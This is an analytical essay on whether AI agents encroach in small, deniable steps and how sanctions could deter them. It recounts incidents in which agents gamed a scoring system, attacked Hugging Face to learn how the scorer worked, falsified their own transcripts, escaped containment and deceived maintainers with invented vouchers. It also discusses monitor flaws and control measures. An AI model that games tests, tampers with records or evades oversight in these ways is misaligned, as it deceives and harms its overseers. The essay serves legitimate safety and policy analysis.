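An AI model did the classifying, and the investigators did not have time to check it carefully. Still, the first two rows are about passing the test. The third is closer to the general interest in access and resources that the salami argument assumes, though agents seem to have wanted the access mainly so that they and other agents could pass.

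ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be passed honestly because they have no permitted solution. As in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, a blocked official route seems to have influenced the AI systems' behaviour more than any threat did.

If the salami argument is right, agents would limit themselves to acts that people would tolerate. The investigators found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking the next step, but rarely about how to avoid being noticed by people. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90 per cent of the more than 500 agents active on the message board at the time joined in.

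The agents showed some restraint. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that left Hugging Face's machines running though it could have deleted them. A third asked the other agents whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and one of them vetoed the idea as manipulative. In these examples, the agents held back on ethical grounds and did not mention how people might respond.

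None of the agents informed on the others, and at most six considered telling a human what was going on. This counts somewhat against the view that copies of a model would not cooperate, but nobody had offered the agents a reward for reporting, and OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents.

### A penalty that did not exist

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They did not think they could safely submit such an answer, because they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not using that kind of scorer, so an agent could have submitted the answer and passed.

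An imaginary penalty therefore discouraged a small, quiet violation, but the agents later committed a much larger one. The penalty depended on the scorer noticing the cheating, so the agents had a reason to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. Their attempt to do this led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and these entries all appeared to be small tests. Under the salami argument, an agent facing a severe penalty will choose a smaller offence, but an agent may also attack whatever detects the offence.

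Some of the transcripts also show the loss of marginal deterrence. Agents that had already seen an illegitimate answer called themselves "poisoned", because they expected to fail whatever they did next. Other agents recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' tasks, arguing that the recruits had no score left to lose. One recruit agreed to end its run early, despite having a very large budget left, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, an agent that still expected to pass called off a similar experiment because it estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10 per cent.

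These few examples come from an enormous record, and some of the volunteers also wrote that they wanted to help the others. But the examples suggest that the agents did weigh penalties, and that the penalty they cared about was failing the task. Several ended their own runs voluntarily. A threat of shutdown would probably have deterred them only before they submitted their answers.

### Deception in a government test

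Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, so they are far from independent.

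In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This agent did try to make its conduct deniable, and to deceive people rather than a scoring program. But the act was not small. If it had worked, the malicious code could have reached anyone who used the software. It's also unclear how far the agent understood that the people were real. AISI describes the evidence as mixed. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but it behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

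Anthropic had already reported three other cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests run by an outside company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation of all these incidents. The models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were reckless in pursuit of a narrow goal. Such recklessness is nearly the opposite of salami tactics, which rely on small, deniable steps.

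Anthropic suspects that training is part of the cause. To test this, it trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It did so more than the same model before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The threat of shutdown did not change in this comparison, so rewarded cheating can lead to serious violations without any change in that threat.

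### Which incidents resemble salami tactics

The smallest acts came to light last, on 25 September, when OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) describes two of them in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one, agents found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. In the other, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

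The table compares the better-documented incidents with Maass's four features.

| Incident | Rivalry | Fait accompli | Limited scope | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal service, May–July | Doubtful | Yes | At first | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
| AISI's tests, July | Doubtful | Attempted | No | Yes, later agents reused accounts |
| US government websites, summer | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Several incidents |

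The evidence for rivalry is weak in all of these incidents. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score from a scoring program, and nothing suggests they were competing with people for lasting control. Small acts also count as salami tactics only if the agent keeps them small on purpose. The acts on government websites were small, but an agent that is only collecting data will often do something small without deliberately limiting itself.

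### Incidents nobody noticed

Large violations attract attention. AISI discovered its incident because a security monitor flagged unusual data transfers, and OpenAI's internal service came under closer scrutiny after it crashed. An agent that quietly kept an old password would have caused neither an alert nor a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents committed 20 conspicuous violations and 1,000 inconspicuous ones, and that people found 90 per cent of the conspicuous ones and 1 per cent of the rest. The record would contain 18 conspicuous violations and 10 inconspicuous ones. Conspicuous violations would make up most of the record but only about 2 per cent of all violations.

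The incidents of 2026 show signs of this problem, because people found more cases whenever they looked harder. Anthropic discovered its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and Anadolu Agency reported that those cases dated back to April. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Only a handful of these cases are public in any detail. A full list, including minor cases, would be much better evidence about salami tactics than the famous cases, and pooling such lists across companies would make it easier to infer intent.

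The record is also skewed in other ways. Most known cases come from cyber tests, which reward persistence and run many thousands of times with safeguards off. Companies decide what to publish, and they might describe a dramatic incident more fully than an embarrassing one. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators suspected the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful models, though that seems unlikely for an attack that the victim had already reported to the police.

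Missing records cannot support the salami argument by themselves, because undetected restraint looks the same as no restraint. The Hugging Face transcripts are useful because they cover over 90 per cent of what agents did on the message board that week, including acts that triggered no alarm. Even in this fuller record, agents rarely took care to avoid human attention. The investigators warn that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that it made mistakes and was one of the models under investigation. The scope they agreed with OpenAI also excluded whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions.

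### How people responded

OpenAI responded to the attack in stages. On 20 July, after connecting its own alerts with Hugging Face's report, it blocked ExploitGym and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also stopped any research run in which an advanced model could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI says it then reviewed the workloads one at a time.

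Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI put a two-week pause on training aimed at preparing models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Work on customer products continued. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August. Experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI expected its new controls to add 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of its training.

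The second pause came in September, after a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in its controls and contacted an outside chatbot. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that the company learned of this only afterwards. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. The Straits Times reports that before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

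Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. Delays in the table are measured from the start of each incident.

| Incident | Detection | Disclosure | Sanction | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal service, from 12 May | 2 weeks, with no decisive action until 5 July | About 3 months | Service taken offline, access cancelled | 2 days later |
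| Claude models in outside tests, from April | About 3 months | 3 to 4 months | Evaluations and riskier training paused | Mostly by 31 August |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 2 days by Hugging Face, 9 by OpenAI | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI | Research model halted, other training paused | Gradual, largest run on 28 August |
| AISI's tests, from 25 July | 3 days | 10 days | All runs stopped within an hour of the alert | No date given |
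| US government websites, summer | Not stated | Weeks or months | Agencies warned | Not applicable |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet, 20 September | Afterwards | About 5 days | Training of most capable models paused | 1 October |
| Anthropic model gaming its rewards in training, February | Within days | By 31 August | Three days of training discarded | From an earlier version of the model |

Detection was slow compared with the agents' speed. The agents went from first accessing Hugging Face's private data to controlling much of its infrastructure in about a day, and OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible until more than a week later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced an attack by "an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose it was. An agent that can finish before anyone notices has less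 need for small steps, which is close to what Schram's model predicts for quick seizures.

Governments imposed fewer direct sanctions than the companies did. AISI stopped its own tests, but the developers chose the other pauses themselves. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers. Condon reports that Trump also said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

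### Whether shutdown was the only option

The salami argument depends on people having no reliable response milder than a ruinous shutdown. In 2026 developers cancelled access, stopped individual runs, suspended one kind of training and locked away a model. Anthropic used an even milder sanction in February, when it noticed an unfinished model gaming its rewards. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and continued from an earlier version. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that produces them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments.

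Nearly all of these responses were measures of denial and repair. They made a repeat less likely to succeed and may have improved safety. But there is little sign that the agents had expected any of them, so they provide almost no evidence about deterrence.

The milder sanctions were also not very reliable. OpenAI's first clean-up, on 5 and 6 July, wiped the message board, but agents had a new one running two days later. On 23 July the company reported that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced stricter security. In October METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations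 have not verified this. In the terms of Maass's model, milder sanctions had a low r, but their v was well below 1.

Competition could raise r, even for a short pause, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke in August of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to keep advancing and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere. Anthropic has called for an industry-wide way to slow down that outsiders could verify. A company would lose less ground if its rivals had to pause too.

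Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, so locking it away disrupted no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did have customers, also took part in the attack, and OpenAI did not withdraw it. That is what one would expect if customers' dependence on a system protects it from punishment. But GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents, and the version on sale had safeguards that the test version lacked, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the two models differently even without considering its customers.

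## Rules and sanctions meant to stop step-by-step encroachment

Developers' repairs in 2026 disrupted few people, but agents sometimes returned within days. A better remedy must keep working when an agent tries again, and people must be willing to use it every time.

### Five countermeasures and a billing agent

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass derived one countermeasure from each of the five conditions that favour a challenger in his model. He wrote them for American policymakers, but each has a rough counterpart for an AI agent.

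| Countermeasure | Example for the billing agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make retaliation cheaper | Withdraw one tool, or keep a fallback system ready | The agent uses another tool, or staff forget how to run the fallback |
| Prevent irreversible changes | Permissions expire, and new ones start after a delay | Staff renew everything by default |
| Raise the cost of acting | A second person approves new access | The agent looks for a way round the check |
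| Watch for repetition | Keep one record of every breach by an account | A new model starts with a clean record |
| Discourage larger ambitions | Apply restrictions to copies and successors too | The agent has no such ambitions, or does not care about its copies |

Maass recommends preparing a range of milder responses in advance, so that retaliating does less harm to the defender. The billing company, for example, could stop the agent from editing accounts but still let it send invoices. OpenAI built this kind of response into GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes automated classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop whatever looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may then review the action and let the task continue. Stopping one task does so little harm that OpenAI can do it on weak evidence, although it warns that the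 system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A fallback system makes shutdown less drastic. If staff can still issue invoices by hand, switching the agent off means a few slow days instead of weeks without income. But people lose skills they never use, so staff would have to practise, perhaps by running the billing without the agent for one day each quarter.

Expiring permissions limit how much access an agent can accumulate. Suppose the agent picks up one unnecessary permission a month. If permissions never expire, it has 24 after two years. If each lasts three months, it never has more than three. But if staff approve nine in ten renewals without reviewing them, it still has about 17 after two years. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on whether anyone asks why the agent needs the access.

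Maass also stresses time to react, because the rebels at Baton Rouge and the Russian soldiers in Crimea took control before local authorities could respond. AI agents can move faster than either. A company cannot make its staff react much faster, so it can delay the changes instead. If new permissions took effect only after 24 hours, someone would have time to object.

Threats of later punishment depend on the defender's will to carry them out, so Maass prefers defences that make a seizure difficult. He would also let the aggressor see as much of these defences as possible without weakening them. With AI agents, however, a company might do better to disclose that a check exists but keep its details private, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely to learn how a scoring program worked.

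The evidence for these countermeasures is indirect, since Maass's cases show what happened in Spain and Ukraine without most of them. He also admits that challengers tend to choose places that the defender doesn't value enough to protect. Similarly, few companies would pay for a quarterly billing drill because of one old password. Still, unlike any punishment, an expired permission stops an agent whether or not it understands threats or cares about its future.

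### Shutdown at the first violation

The simplest sanction would be to switch an agent off at its first unauthorized step, however small. If people reliably followed this rule, no agent could encroach safely by keeping its steps small. But the rule would also remove marginal deterrence, because an agent that had already taken a small unauthorized step would face no greater penalty for taking a large one.

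Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an economics essay first published in 1970, wrote that a thief who will lose his hand for stealing five dollars may as well take $5,000. To prevent this, he argued, the expected penalty must rise at least as fast as the expected gain, so that nobody profits by choosing a larger offence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gains 2 from a small breach and 10 from a large one, and loses 40 if it is shut down. People detect 20 per cent of small breaches and 50 per cent of large ones. The table shows the agent's expected net gain. In the last column, the agent has already made a small breach, perhaps by accident, and is sure that people will punish it.

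| Penalty for a small breach | Penalty for a large breach | Small breach | Large breach | Large breach after a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | −6 | −10 | +10 |
| 15 | 40 | −1 | −10 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 40 | +1 | −10 | −7.5 |

An agent with a clean record obeys under either of the first two schedules. After a slip, an agent under the flat penalty has nothing more to lose, so it gains the full 10 from a large breach. Under the second schedule, a large breach still carries a 50 per cent chance of losing another 25, which is enough to deter the agent. Under the third schedule, small breaches bring a net gain.

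The company has no penalty harsher than shutdown, so it can widen the gap between the penalties for small and large breaches only by punishing small ones less. In this example, the penalty for a small breach has to be above 10 to make small breaches unprofitable, and below 20 to deter an agent that has already committed one from going further. A company that didn't know how much the agent gains from breaches could easily set a penalty outside that range.

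One clear advantage of the flat rule is that an agent cannot commit a large breach once it is shut down. The danger is that it will commit one between the slip and the shutdown, which were sometimes weeks apart in 2026. If the company could detect every slip within seconds, marginal deterrence would hardly matter.

### California's three-strikes law

In 1994 California adopted a law that came close to a flat penalty for some repeat offenders. A person with one serious or violent conviction, or "strike", received double the normal sentence for the next felony. With two strikes, any further felony carried a sentence of 25 years to life, or three times the normal sentence if that was longer. Someone with two strikes could face much the same sentence for theft as for robbery.

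Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, studied people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. She compared people who had committed the same earlier crimes in a different order. On her reading of the three-strikes law, someone who had committed a burglary and then a theft faced a third strike, because the burglary started the count, while someone who had committed the theft first faced only a second. She examined how the difference between the two groups changed after 1994.

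People who faced a third strike under California's three-strikes law became 14 percentage points less likely to reoffend within two years, a fall of 28 per cent. Those who did reoffend were about 9 points more likely to commit a violent crime and 8.5 points more likely to offend outside California. Iyengar estimated that the law prevented 148,000 non-violent and 74,000 violent crimes a year by discouraging people from offending at all, but added 21,000 violent crimes because the remaining offenders had less reason to avoid violence. On her figures, the law still reduced violent crime in California by about 53,000 offences a year.

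The violent share may also have risen because the law deterred mostly less violent people. Suppose that before the law 50 of every 100 people with two strikes reoffended, 15 of them violently, and that afterwards 36 did, 14 of them violently. The violent share would rise from 30 to 39 per cent without anyone switching to a worse crime. Iyengar acknowledged that she had no systematic way to separate the two explanations. She thought at least some people had switched, because burglaries fell while robberies, which have a similar aim but involve force, rose.

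The comparison has a more basic problem. The California statute appears to count only serious or violent felonies as strikes, even after the first strike. If so, a burglary and a theft add up to one strike in either order, and many of the people Iyengar compared faced the same sentence. Her results would then need a different explanation.

Two other studies used a different method and support part of the theory. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared states and found that these laws were associated with 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 per cent more in the long run. They suggested that a few criminals who feared the longer sentences were killing victims and witnesses. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, used data from 188 cities between 1980 and 2000 and also found that the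 laws were associated with more homicides.

But Iyengar found that murder decreased, which she attributed to the death penalty, since it still made murder riskier than other crimes. She also noted that states other than California rarely used their laws. Marvell and Moody found that homicides increased in almost all of the 24 states with such a law, but a law that prosecutors seldom applied seems unlikely to have raised them by a quarter.

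The research on three-strikes laws therefore gives only weak evidence that flat penalties make offences worse. The reasoning is still plausible for AI agents, and the "poisoned" agents in the Hugging Face transcripts are a closer example of it than California's offenders. Agents that tamper with the systems recording their behaviour are also comparable to offenders who kill witnesses. But the size of the effect in California can't be applied to AI agents, because California's offenders knew what prison was and had decades of life to lose, while an AI agent may care about nothing beyond its current task.

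### Adding up small violations

Three-strikes laws are also an example of a cumulative trigger, a rule under which several violations together bring a response that no single one would. This is the most direct remedy for salami tactics because it counts small violations together. Stigler's essay shows why it might work. If each offence has a 2 per cent chance of being detected, someone who commits 50 has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

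The designer of such a rule has to decide which violations count. California counted only listed offences, and Iyengar found that people without a strike who reoffended became 8 percentage points less likely to commit a listed offence. Some may have moved to crimes that did not count. Similarly, if a company counted unauthorized permissions but not unauthorized copies of data, an AI agent could collect copies instead.

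If a cumulative trigger counts every violation equally, ten expired passwords would set it off but one seizure of the payroll system would not. Stigler pointed out that criminals already have a reason to prefer rare, large offences to frequent, small ones, because the risk of being caught grows with each offence. A cumulative trigger strengthens that reason unless it gives large violations more weight.

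The counting period matters as much as the threshold. If the company acts on the tenth violation within 30 days, a patient agent can commit nine every 30 days, or about 110 a year, without triggering a response. But if violations stay on the record forever, an honest agent that makes two mistakes a month reaches ten in five months.

Rules may work better if they count what an agent holds rather than what it has done. If an agent may never hold more than ten permissions beyond those its job requires, it gains nothing by acquiring them slowly. The company can apply this rule without judging the agent's intent, and the rule also covers access that staff granted carelessly. But the company can list permissions and passwords much more easily than it can measure how far its staff have come to depend on the agent. It would also have to add up the holdings of all the agent's copies, or ten copies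 could hold a hundred extra permissions between them.

Someone has to decide when the agent has reached the limit, and that person's interests can affect the decision. Iyengar reports that in California, an offender arrested in Kern County was over 13 times more likely to go to prison under the three-strikes law than one arrested in San Francisco. In 1996, judges also regained the power to disregard earlier strikes. In the billing company, the finance team understands the agent best but would suffer most from losing it. Stigler warned that an enforcement agency needs incentives, not just instructions, to enforce a rule well. The company could give the decision to a security team that isn't judged on whether invoices go out on time.

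The response also has to be one that people will carry out. If the rules required a ruinous shutdown after the tenth small violation, the company would find a reason to ignore that violation and the ones after it. A freeze on new access and a full audit would be easier to impose, and the audit might show whether anything harsher was necessary.

### Clear lines and vague ones

An agent that knows the exact limit can go right up to it without penalty. If the company takes back all extra permissions once the agent acquires more than 10, the agent will take 10. If the agent knows only that the limit lies somewhere between 8 and 12, with every point equally likely, it will stop at 8, because taking a ninth permission would carry a 25 per cent chance of losing them all.

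But the agent in this example believes that the limit exists. An agent that reaches nine without any reaction learns something about where the limit is, and it may conclude that there isn't one. A vague limit also makes it easier for the company to do nothing, since a manager can always decide that a violation was not quite serious enough to act on. It may also lead an honest agent to refuse useful work because it cannot tell whether the work is allowed.

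In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend vagueness in deterrence between states. American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws often use deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people.

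The first example may show less than they suggest, because rivals might have left the grid alone for other reasons. A vague threat meant to deter a catastrophic attack has also not stopped frequent smaller intrusions, as the stability–instability paradox would predict. The legal example depends on courts, which have worked out what "reasonable" means over thousands of cases. An AI agent would have no comparable record to consult unless its developer supplied one.

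A company can be exact about mild sanctions, so that any use of an expired password ends that access on the same day, and less exact about how many such incidents would lead to retraining or shutdown. Even small violations then have consequences, and the agent cannot calculate how many it could commit without risking the severe sanctions.

### Making compliance safer

A threat works only if obeying it protects the target from punishment, a part of deterrence called assurance. Suppose a company shuts down 30 per cent of encroaching agents each year but also replaces 25 per cent of well-behaved ones with newer models. If an agent regards replacement as no better than shutdown, good behaviour lowers its risk by only five percentage points. The company could strengthen the incentive without harsher threats by promising to keep well-behaved agents in service for a fixed term, or to store retired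 models instead of deleting them. The first promise could be expensive if a much better model came out during the term.

An amnesty for honest reports would address the problem of an agent that has broken a rule by accident and, because it already faces the penalty, has no reason to stop. An agent that accidentally widened its own permissions could report it, give up the extra permissions and face no penalty. The company could limit the amnesty to breaches it had not yet discovered. Otherwise an encroaching agent could keep its gains until discovery was near and then confess.

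These promises also have to be believable. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, so a model has some reason to doubt what it reads about its own future. A public record of kept promises might help, since later models could learn of it in training. The proposal to give AI systems legal rights goes further, because a court could enforce a contract even against the developer. It is an open question whether assurances change how current models behave, and they would probably have little effect on a system that cares only about its present task.

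### Sabotage threats between states

The most developed proposal for deterrence in AI concerns governments. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicted that if a rival tried to build an AI system far more capable than people, any great power would threaten to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even missiles. They proposed turning these threats into a stable arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, the challenger taking small steps would be the state or company building the AI system, not the system itself.

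The main red line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of such systems, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and argues that MAIM fails several of them. Hendrycks and Khoja later replied to several critics of the plan, including David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay. The table lists the essay's objections beside the relevant replies.

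| Issue | MIRI | Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A recursion might be over before anyone could respond | Most projections give months or years |
| Gradual progress | No single step would clearly cross the line | Talks and mild early sabotage can show where the limits are |
| Monitoring | States need inspections to make the threat work, but need the threat to get inspections | Spying is possible already, and pressure gives rivals a reason to accept inspections |
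| Effect of sabotage | It would delay a project but not stop it | Delay and the cost of protection still make a race less attractive |

MIRI's point about gradual progress is an argument about salami tactics. Each new model helps researchers a little more than the last, so a country could approach full automation without any single release obviously justifying an attack. OpenAI took such a step with Astra, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes as the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Nobody would bomb a data centre over that step, and the next may be just as small.

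Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors on their own would be recognisable, but a clear end point does not help much with the steps before it. Their escalation ladder, a planned series of responses that begins with covert sabotage and becomes more severe, is a better answer because graduated sanctions suit gradual progress better than a single red line does. It still requires a state to know how far its rival has got, and MIRI notes that even developers cannot reliably predict their next model's capabilities.

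MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors can count chips, and a state cannot easily accumulate them in secret. The earlier line has the same advantage as counting an agent's permissions instead of its violations, but it would also delay a great deal of harmless and useful AI.

MAIM also has an assurance problem. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, that a state would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or suffered an attack. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the threat gives the state no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer a determined state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. A state would probably need something in return for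 stopping altogether, and MIRI suggests studying guarantees of a share in the benefits.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies have also written thresholds into their own policies, promising stronger safeguards or a pause if a model becomes too dangerous. The same company sets the threshold, measures whether its model has crossed it and bears the burden of responding.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful companies move ahead. It is also reasonable to object that companies are most tempted to neglect safety when competition is close, so the pledge now lapses when it is most needed. A pledge the company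 would not have kept was worth little, but removing it also shows that developers can move a written threshold as they approach it.

"Critical" is the highest threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had. In one test, Astra had broken out of a protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

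OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Path to Astra*. It had delayed parts of the model's development, strengthened its monitoring and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In a test of attempts to get round cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI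 concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it wanted defenders to be able to use the model to find and fix flaws.

The threshold affected OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI began to act when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, and it restricted the dangerous functions instead of withdrawing the whole model. Both are sensible features of a graduated sanction. But the highest level on the scale led to a delay of several weeks and a restricted release, and OpenAI alone judged when the safeguards were sufficient. In the refusal test, 8.5 per cent of attempts were not refused, so other safeguards would have to catch them. The favourable results come from OpenAI's own tests, in simulated conditions that a capable model might recognise.

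MIRI's general criticism of capability thresholds applies here too. People can extend a model's abilities after testing, by training it further or giving it better tools. A developer that tests a model only once, before release, may therefore miss when it crosses a threshold. Repeating the tests on a fixed schedule would help, provided the developer had decided beforehand how to respond to a bad result.

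### What developers have to report

A regulator can add up small violations only if it hears about them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these incidents by the harm they lead to, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property or the environment. The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

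California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition includes a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit.

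These laws suit large violations. An agent that kept an old password or widened its own permissions would normally cause none of the harms they list, even if thousands of agents did the same. Governments could also require a regular count of minor breaches, sorted by model and by the kind of access gained, without having to decide whether each was deliberate. Companies would have a reason to undercount if a high total brought penalties. A regulator could reduce that temptation by punishing companies for hiding breaches rather than for reporting many.
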